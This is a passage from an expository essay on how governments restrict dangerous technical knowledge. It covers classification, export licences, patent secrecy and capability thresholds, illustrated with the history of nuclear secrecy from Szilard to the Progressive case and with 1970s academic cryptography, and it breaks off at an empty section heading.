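# Government controls on dangerous technical knowledge, and the use of capability thresholds

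## What information controls and capability thresholds are

An information control is a government measure that limits who may publish, receive or export technical knowledge, software or data. Governments have applied such controls to nuclear physics, cryptography, computing, virology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some controls cover a whole subject, while others apply only at or above a stated level of capability.

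US nuclear law controls information about an entire subject. Its category of secret nuclear information, Restricted Data, includes "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, 2018). Officials presume that new information within the definition is secret until they have reviewed it, so they initially treat even a minor detail of a bomb as secret, as they would a complete blueprint.

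A capability threshold is a stated level of what a technology can do, above which a restriction applies. US encryption export rules of the mid-1990s set one by key length. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. According to *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a National Research Council study of US cryptography policy, companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys under fairly liberal rules, while stronger encryption usually needed a State Department licence. Two products that did the same job could therefore face different rules because of key length alone.

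### The instruments

Governments ordinarily protect their own secrets by classifying them. An authorised official marks information confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage its release could cause. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets up the general US system, limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Classification binds officials, contractors and others with authorised access as soon as the official makes the decision. It does not normally apply to a chemist working alone with private money. Under nuclear law, however, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify private work by a written decision. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported at least two such cases, both involving lasers that separate isotopes.

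A prior restraint is an order from a court or an agency that forbids a publication before it happens. It can bind anyone, including a newspaper with no ties to the government. It differs from punishment after publication, which comes when readers already have the text. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the heavy presumption US courts apply against prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, classified documents about the Vietnam War.

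The US government can impose a secrecy order on an inventor after a patent application is filed and before it is published. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen applications and refer those that raise concerns to a defence agency or another interested agency. According to the USPTO notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office must withhold the patent if the head of that agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must keep it secret or risk fines or prison. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Only 76 of the 674 new orders in the five years to 2024 went to private inventors.

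An export licence is permission that the sender must get before a controlled item goes abroad. The Commerce Department licenses most goods with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department licenses arms. An individual who breaks the Commerce rules can face a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both for each violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*.

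A funding condition binds only those who take the money, from the moment they accept it. The Energy Department, for example, may require a grant holder to clear a paper before publication. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an author who broke the terms of such a grant could face sanctions even if the paper was free of export rules. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available*, a guide for its researchers, also warns that university research stops counting as "fundamental" once the university or its staff agree to restrictions on publishing the results. The work then loses an exemption from export rules.

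In voluntary review before publication, the developer shows the work to the government first and keeps the right to release it. No one has a legal duty to take part. The current American example is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. Under the order, AI developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

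### Dual-use items, deemed exports and published information

Most of the technologies in this history are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. Nestor quotes a British brigadier general who pointed out after the First World War that the dynamite that blasts a quarry is just as useful to an army engineer. Banning dynamite would also close the quarry, so governments usually license dual-use goods instead of banning them.

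The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's licensing office, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence (*Export*, 2016). Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the SLAC national physics laboratory in California, lists ordinary ways a release can happen: a visitor reads the specifications, two colleagues talk, or somebody gives hands-on training. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected individuals, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports* page.

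The Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* section exempts unclassified technology and software from the Commerce Department's export rules once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Material qualifies if it is available in an open library, presented at a conference that anyone may attend, or posted on a public website. A manuscript sent to a journal also qualifies if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The exemption does not cover some encryption software or files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun.

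Under these rules, an engineer may need a licence to show a controlled drawing to one foreign colleague, but does not need one to post an unclassified drawing on the open internet. The exemption protects scientific publishing, but it also makes export licences a poor tool for stopping publication.

### Knowledge, objects and access

Objects such as machines and chips are easier to control than information. Each object is in one place at a time, customs officers can stop it, and its maker can count how many exist.

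Knowledge is hard to control because the person who passes it on still has it, copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can make a reader forget it. Under Executive Order 13526, a US agency can reclassify information that it has properly released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing attention to it. A leak does not automatically declassify a secret, but that rule only stops officials from discussing what outsiders can already read. Patent secrecy orders cannot undo a disclosure either. US law allows inventors to publish first and apply for a patent within a set period, and Nestor argues that a 2013 reform widened this gap, so that an order may arrive after the disclosure it was meant to prevent.

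Sometimes the damaging information is a single short fact. A history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website treats the bombing of Hiroshima as the first major declassification of US atomic information. The explosion showed other countries that a fission weapon was possible, so they could work towards one with confidence, even though it did not reveal the design.

Access to a service differs from possession of the technology because the provider keeps the technology on its own computers, answers requests from users and can cut them off. When the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two models, the company withdrew both from all users. It could do so because the users had never held the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept using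 the models. Whether access counts as an export is a separate question. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the order, points out that the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

### The three parts of a threshold

A threshold combines a thing to measure, a level and a consequence. In the encryption rules, these were key length, 40 bits and the need for a State Department licence. For US arms sales to most buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government must notify Congress 30 days before it completes a sale of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more. For a group of close allies, the level is $25 million. The consequence is mild, since the sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a law to block or change it. A high level with a ban above it is a very different policy from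 a low level with a notice requirement above it, though people tend to argue about the level.

The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. A direct measure tests for the dangerous ability itself. A proxy measure is something easier to observe that tends to rise with the danger, such as key length, the price of a weapon or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Executive Order 14409 calls for a direct measure. Agencies are to test AI models' cyber capabilities on classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

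Proxies remain in use because they are convenient. A designer knows the key length before writing any code, and an inspector can check it in minutes. A direct test can't be run until there is something to test, which is usually late in development, and its quality depends on the skill of the people who wrote it.

Suppose that a country makes ten models of a laboratory machine, with speeds from 1 to 10. Models 4, 7, 9 and 10 could help somebody build a weapon, and the other six are harmless. The government cannot tell directly which models are dangerous, so it requires an export licence for any model above a chosen speed.

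| Licence required from speed | Models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole subject) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering the line from 9 to 7 catches one more dangerous model and one more harmless one. Lowering it again to 4 catches the last dangerous model and two more harmless ones. The best line depends on how the government weighs the two errors. It is 4 if missing a dangerous model is worse than licensing two harmless ones, 9 if missing one is less bad than licensing a single harmless one, and 7 if the answer is in between.

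No line eliminates both kinds of error, because harmless model 8 is faster than dangerous model 4. Eliminating both requires a better measure. A perfect direct test would rank all four dangerous models above the other six, so one line could separate them.

### Arguments for and against thresholds

The simplest argument for a threshold is that it exempts most activity from control. With the threshold at 7, six of the ten models need no licence, and the licensing office can spend its time on four applications instead of ten.

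Thresholds are also attractive because they can make decisions more predictable. The National Research Council compared the two US export lists of the 1990s. The munitions list used broad categories, and officials could take as long as they needed over an application and refuse it on very general grounds, with no review by a court. The Commerce list used performance parameters. Officials had 120 days to decide and could refuse only on specific grounds. They also had to review the list periodically and consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get something comparable elsewhere. This is decent evidence that exporters were treated very differently under the two styles of control, but the statutes behind the lists explain part of the difference. The 120-day limit, for example, was a separate legal requirement and did not follow from the use of performance parameters.

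A threshold does not make a rule predictable if the threshold is secret. Secrecy causes the same problem in the patent system, which does not use thresholds. The last readable version of the Patent Office's list of sensitive topics, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators, and later versions are almost entirely blacked out. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified, which could similarly leave AI developers unable to tell whether a model qualifies, though they can ask the government.

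Critics of thresholds can point out that people design around them. In the invented example, the maker of model 7 could sell it at speed 6.9. In the 1990s, a company could leave the cipher out of its product and supply a "socket" where a foreign customer could plug in a strong one. US officials responded by controlling the sockets too, although the written regulations did not mention them.

Thresholds also become outdated as technology improves. If ordinary product improvements raise the speed of each of the six harmless machines by two points, a threshold of 7 covers three of them instead of one. The 40-bit limit became outdated in a different way, as computers became fast enough to break the ciphers that companies were free to export. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the figure of 40. It wanted the limit "adjusted upward periodically as technology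 evolves", Tech Monitor reported.

The hardest objection to answer is that something below the threshold can still be dangerous. Model 4 is slow and dangerous, and a licensing office that looks only at speed will approve it unless the threshold is low enough to cover nearly everything. US export law deals with this by adding a rule about the buyer. Officials can refuse the export of an item that is on no control list if it is going to a military end use or to an organisation known to be spreading weapons.

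## Nuclear secrecy, 1939 to 1979

Physicists were the first to try to keep nuclear research secret, and they had no legal power over one another. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been looking since 1933 for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. The central idea, as Weart describes it in *Scientists with a secret*, was that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. After ten rounds, one neutron would have become 1,024.

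Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Senior British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent and disliked secrecy on principle. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus with neutrons, a process called fission.

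### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Szilard heard the news in New York in January 1939 and went to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to argue for secrecy. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, and Szilard by assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

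On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the main French group in Paris. He warned of extremely dangerous bombs "in the hands of certain governments", but said he was writing only to explain a cable he might send some weeks later. No cable came. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy, so the French group had good reason to expect that Columbia would publish. In March the group announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

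The Columbia group had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi hated the idea, but he agreed to accept the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, he saw no secret left to protect. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the number that mattered most. A chain reaction needs more than one, with enough extra to make up for neutrons that escape or that other atoms absorb.

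On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and friend of one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled a detailed scheme to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who made a discovery first. Editors would delay printing them until publication was certain to do no harm, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. This addressed the main professional drawback of secrecy, losing credit for a discovery. Two leading British physicists backed the scheme, a group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted it could work.

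Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, since an American news service had already reported similar work. They had misunderstood the report, which concerned neutrons that appear seconds after fission, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, and Joliot answered that he favored publishing now.

The French had other reasons, which Weart reconstructed from their later recollections. Joliot believed in open science. His team needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only known sponsors were two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. They also expected that manuscripts passed around four countries would reach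 Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Later in April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but said it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. On those terms any one laboratory could wreck the agreement, and each had a reason to publish as soon as it suspected that another would.

The French paper of 22 April put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office. Both governments then supported research, and the paper may also have helped start the Soviet effort.

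### Voluntary review in 1940

Once war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, continued to publish. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to arrange for secrecy, and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had made their names. The committee did nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

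Szilard had already begun to keep individual papers from being published. In February he had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, and agreed only after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, made the same request. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and agreed to delay its publication.

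This method worked only if Szilard heard about a paper in time. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process in Turner's paper. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to set up a more reliable system, a review panel for uranium papers. Journal editors agreed to send him anything on fission. Panel members read the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones and sent the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note thanking them for their public spirit. Within a few weeks he had imposed what Weart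 calls total censorship on American fission research, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

Breit's plan differed little from the one that had failed in 1939. But by June 1940, German troops were overrunning France, and foreign rivals who might have published first had gone silent. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard and his friends had needed the agreement of every laboratory.

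### What withholding achieved

Carbon mattered because many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, while absorbing almost none of them. Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found that graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable. German scientists who made the same measurement later in 1940 got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, which is scarce, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, agrees that the German programme might have gone very differently.

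The American silence about carbon measurements is a strong case for withholding a single result, though its success depended on luck. The Germans had mismeasured carbon on their own, and the silence left their error uncorrected. If they had measured it accurately, the silence would have achieved nothing. Publication would have helped them only if they had trusted the American figure over their own and then found the money and graphite for a large reactor.

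Withholding papers also drew attention to the research. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had worked on fission, noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles on the atomic nucleus. He concluded that the United States had made the subject secret, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. His letter's influence is hard to judge, since Soviet spies were also reporting on Allied research. Unlike the missing carbon figure, which outsiders could not notice, the drop in publications across a whole field was visible to any specialist.

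Secrecy slowed the Americans too. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, failed to circulate a British draft report on whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Quist believes that this, together with Breit's secretiveness, probably caused a significant delay. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the practice of telling scientists only what they needed for their tasks had been even worse. Without it, he argued, the Americans would have realised in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium for a bomb, and would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Szilard was guessing and had a grievance, but he had also started the secrecy himself.

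Historians disagree about how well Szilard did. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, says his self-censorship effort largely collapsed when Joliot refused to cooperate. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by the researcher Katja Grace, credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print and encouraging later secrecy, but says his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reads Grace as finding "at best limited or ambiguous success", and contrasts this with the more sceptical view of the philosopher Toby Ord, who points to Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project. Weart concludes that the attempt of 1939 "failed disastrously", but that the secrecy of 1940, though late, was far better than none. Weart's view fits the evidence best, since the French published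 the figure that set off rival programmes but nobody published the figure for carbon.

### Restricted Data and the Atomic Energy Acts

In 1942 the US Army took charge of the bomb project, soon known as the Manhattan Project, and security officers took over responsibility for secrecy from journal editors. After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. The first draft of the new law, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found it difficult to draw a line between the two. During the debate, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada, and Congress decided to control the whole subject.

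The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The 1954 Act that replaced it added the "design" of weapons and otherwise changed the definition only slightly. Because the definition included power generation, plans for a civilian power station fell into the same category as plans for a bomb.

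The definition depends on what information is about, regardless of who produced it or paid for it, so a private idea can be secret. Unlike ordinary classified information, nuclear information that fits the definition is restricted from the moment it exists, and officials can decide only whether to release it. People who work with the law call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Quist points out that a physicist without a security clearance could work something out and then have no right to possess it. The physicist would break the law only by passing the idea to someone who is not authorised to receive it.

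The argument for this rule is that a discovery might be dangerous enough to need control before any official has heard of it. But the rule leaves private researchers unsure which of their own ideas they may discuss. The requirement that the energy secretary or deputy personally decide about private work dates only from 1998, and officials first used it in 2001.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, officials could declassify nuclear information only if publishing it would not harm "the common defense and security". This was a severe test, since almost any technical fact might help an enemy a little. The 1954 Act allowed declassification if publication would not create "undue risk", which let officials weigh risks against benefits, and it required them to review the secrets continuously. President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries, and American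 companies wanted to build reactors. From 1955, companies could get permits to use some data that remained secret.

The 1954 Act also created an intermediate category for information mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons. Its name, Formerly Restricted Data, is misleading because the information is still secret, though military staff can see it with an ordinary security clearance. The energy and defence departments must agree on each transfer out of Restricted Data, and the U.S. Code now lets officials move some information back.

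Officials came to regret declassifying some nuclear data. According to Quist, data that they declassified between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 increased their concern. Officials understood the law to bar them from reclassifying the data. In 1981 Congress gave the Energy Department power to restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including some weapons data that the department had already declassified.

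Under the 1946 Act, a person who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. Someone who disclosed it with only "reason to believe" that it would injure the country or help a foreign one could get ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. This lesser offence was the one that threatened publishers, because it required no intent to do harm. Congress removed the death penalty in 1969. According to the U.S. Code, the maximum is now life imprisonment for the intentional offence, and ten years and a $50,000 fine for the lesser one.

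For three decades the government got private parties to comply simply by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and all four stopped.

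### Why materials have numerical limits

Congress treated nuclear materials differently from the start. Under the 1946 Act, people needed a licence to transfer uranium or thorium ore only above certain quantities. Later limits are more exact. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Regulators generally call uranium "highly enriched" from 20% upwards, because below that level a weapon would need an impractically large mass.

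The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, uses a measure called a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

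The number of significant quantities in a stock of uranium jumps at 20% enrichment. A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.9% contains 19.9 kilograms of uranium-235, about a quarter of a significant quantity (19.9 ÷ 75). At 20%, a hundred kilograms counts as four-fifths of one (20 ÷ 25), although the material has hardly changed. The 20% line is still useful because inspectors can measure both mass and enrichment, and two inspectors will get nearly the same answer.

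Limits based on quantity suit nuclear materials because amounts can be added together, theft leaves a measurable shortfall, and nobody can make a bomb from a few grams. Two stores of 4 kilograms of plutonium, for example, make one significant quantity. Ideas have no comparable unit, and length is a poor guide to their importance. Fermi and Anderson's result for carbon was a single number, while a thousand pages about reactor plumbing might help nobody. The value of a fact also depends on what the reader already knows. McMillan and Abelson saw nothing about weapons in their own letter, but a physicist who had read Turner's paper would have seen the connection at once. To set a threshold for ideas, a legislator would have to specify how much closer each idea brings a given reader to building a weapon.

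A quantity of material can decide when a secrecy rule applies. Quist describes a regulation that required nuclear companies handling more than 100 grams of irradiated reactor fuel to protect their unclassified security plans. Regulators could weigh the fuel instead of measuring how sensitive each plan was.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how much protection it gave to keep bomb designs secret. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and analysts wondered which would be the next, or "Nth", country. The laboratory asked young physicists with no experience in weapons work to design a bomb for an imaginary small country, using only public sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, although government reviewers blacked out most of the technical content.

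David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began in the spring. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their goal was a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer might have revealed, even by raising an eyebrow, that they were on the right track.

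The work took three years and about three person-years of labour. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", and the team then briefed the CIA, the State Department and the other weapons laboratories. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the report, told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The State Department called the design workable in an announcement.

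Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were less confident. Most of their critique of the design remains secret, according to the Nuclear Museum. The team had passed over a simpler type of weapon partly because the harder one was a more appealing problem. In a legible passage, the reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. This makes the finding more worrying, because a team in a hurry could have finished sooner.

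The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone could not stop a capable government from designing a basic atomic bomb, but much weaker evidence about what amateurs could do. Frank told one audience that he doubted just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and could read twenty years of published research that the wartime scientists lacked.

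The team also did not build anything. Frank argued that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that understanding is much harder to transfer. Much of the skill in weapons work is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by practice and by working with experts. The imaginary country would also have needed plutonium, its largest expense. The report estimated that production plants would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. The team saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, without a test explosion. The secrets of the hydrogen bomb might therefore still be worth keeping, even if those of the basic atomic bomb were not.

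The born-secret rule covered the report even though the three men had worked entirely from public sources. Their work was legally Restricted Data, so the laboratory had to give them security clearances to hold it. Reviewers have since blacked out the bibliography, which lists publications that anyone could read, presumably because they judged the selection itself to be informative.

### United States v. The Progressive

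In 1979 the government went to court for the first time to stop a private publisher from printing Restricted Data. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", ran to 3,350 words, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. In February the managing editor sent it to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it, but the magazine refused.

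On 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication. On 26 March he urged both sides to accept mediation. When that failed, he granted a preliminary injunction, to last until the court decided the case.

The presumption against prior restraints has a narrow exception. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices in the majority said the government had to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren (1979) concluded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that Morland's article met this test.

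Warren found that the Pentagon Papers case differed in several ways. Those documents described events between three and twenty years old, and the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. Congress had passed no law forbidding newspapers to print them. The Atomic Energy Act, however, forbade anyone to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren held that "communicate" included printing in a magazine, and he compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime.

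The sides disagreed most sharply about whether there was any secret to protect. The magazine's lawyers said that Morland had used public information that any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had it or could get it. Their experts, whose statements appear in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said that many competent scientists might reach the same result from public documents and reasoning. The government conceded that some of the material was public, but argued that the article also had an unpublished core and that public facts could become dangerous when combined. One of its witnesses, Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950, said that the public literature did not reveal the design in Morland's manuscript.

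Warren sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. As an example, he cited a French team's calculation from the 1930s that left out how neutrons multiply from one fission to the next, an omission no nuclear physicist spotted for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion, which suggested that the knowledge was not easy to find.

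The magazine also defended publication on democratic grounds. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that the article would show readers that secrecy did not protect them, and would let them debate nuclear policy properly. Warren replied that citizens could debate it without the technical details. This is persuasive for most questions about nuclear weapons, but less so for the one Morland raised. He wanted to show that an outsider could discover the secret, which is hard to prove without revealing it.

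Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, though a later court could put that right, while wrongly allowing it might result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Nobody can withdraw a published design, which makes this reasoning attractive, but it would also let a government win simply by describing a terrible outcome. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it will outweigh any harm to the press. Requiring direct and immediate harm is supposed to prevent this, and Warren's findings fit that requirement poorly. He wrote that the article "could" speed up a foreign programme, but a country would still have needed years of work and a great deal of industrial capacity before anyone was in danger.

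The injunction was also awkward to obey. Knoll told MPR (1979) in June that he could not discuss the article's contents, or confirm or deny anything others had published on the subject. *The Milwaukee Sentinel* had by then sent a reporter to public libraries to see what information they held. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* reports that several other publications printed their own accounts of the hydrogen bomb while the case was on appeal. The government dropped the suit once essentially the same information was in print. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

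Because the government dropped the case, no appeal court ruled on Warren's decision. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let officials suppress an idea that a private person had worked out from public sources. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and they expect such a scheme to face the same test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

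## Academic cryptography and the exemption for fundamental research, 1975 to 1985

The Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created, but no American law did the same for cryptography. Publishing classified information about codes was a crime, but that prohibition did not cover a cipher that a professor invented without seeing classified papers. For decades this gap hardly mattered, because almost nobody outside government worked on cryptography. Until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Security Agency (NSA) largely controlled information about cryptography, and the best techniques were confined to military, diplomatic and intelligence use.

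In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key unscrambles it. In RSA, the best-known version, the public key includes the product of two prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret exponent, 7. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and no known method lets an ordinary computer split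 their product in a reasonable time.

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material. But according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA regarded their technique as classified. The history adds, "Now it was out in the open." In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

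### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University where the Stanford group would present more work. He said that the federal arms export rules covered cryptography, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Those rules required a licence to export technical data about weapons, and cipher equipment was on the weapons list. If publishing a paper counted as exporting it, every author in the field needed a licence.

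Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency denied trying to suppress research. Its director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

Hellman had already asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, and they would not tell him. He then turned to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that neither the classification rules nor the Atomic Energy Act stopped him from publishing. A prosecution under the arms export law was possible, but it might not survive a free-speech challenge. Schwartz warned that Stanford could defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him. He also advised Hellman to present the papers of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and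 Steve Pohlig, because the university could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills than a student's. Hellman did so on 10 October, while the students stood on the stage. The government took no action.

Government lawyers soon reached a similar view in private. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. The office thought the government might lawfully require scientists to submit papers for review if the guidelines were precise and authors had procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed, citing an appeal court's decision that upheld the rules for technical data on rockets and missiles. The office answered that the ruling supported controls on blueprints for military equipment but did not settle the question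 for cryptographic ideas.

The opinion stayed unpublished until a House subcommittee put it on the record in February 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Researchers had worked for almost two years under a legal threat without knowing that the government's lawyers thought it unconstitutional.

### How an invention becomes secret

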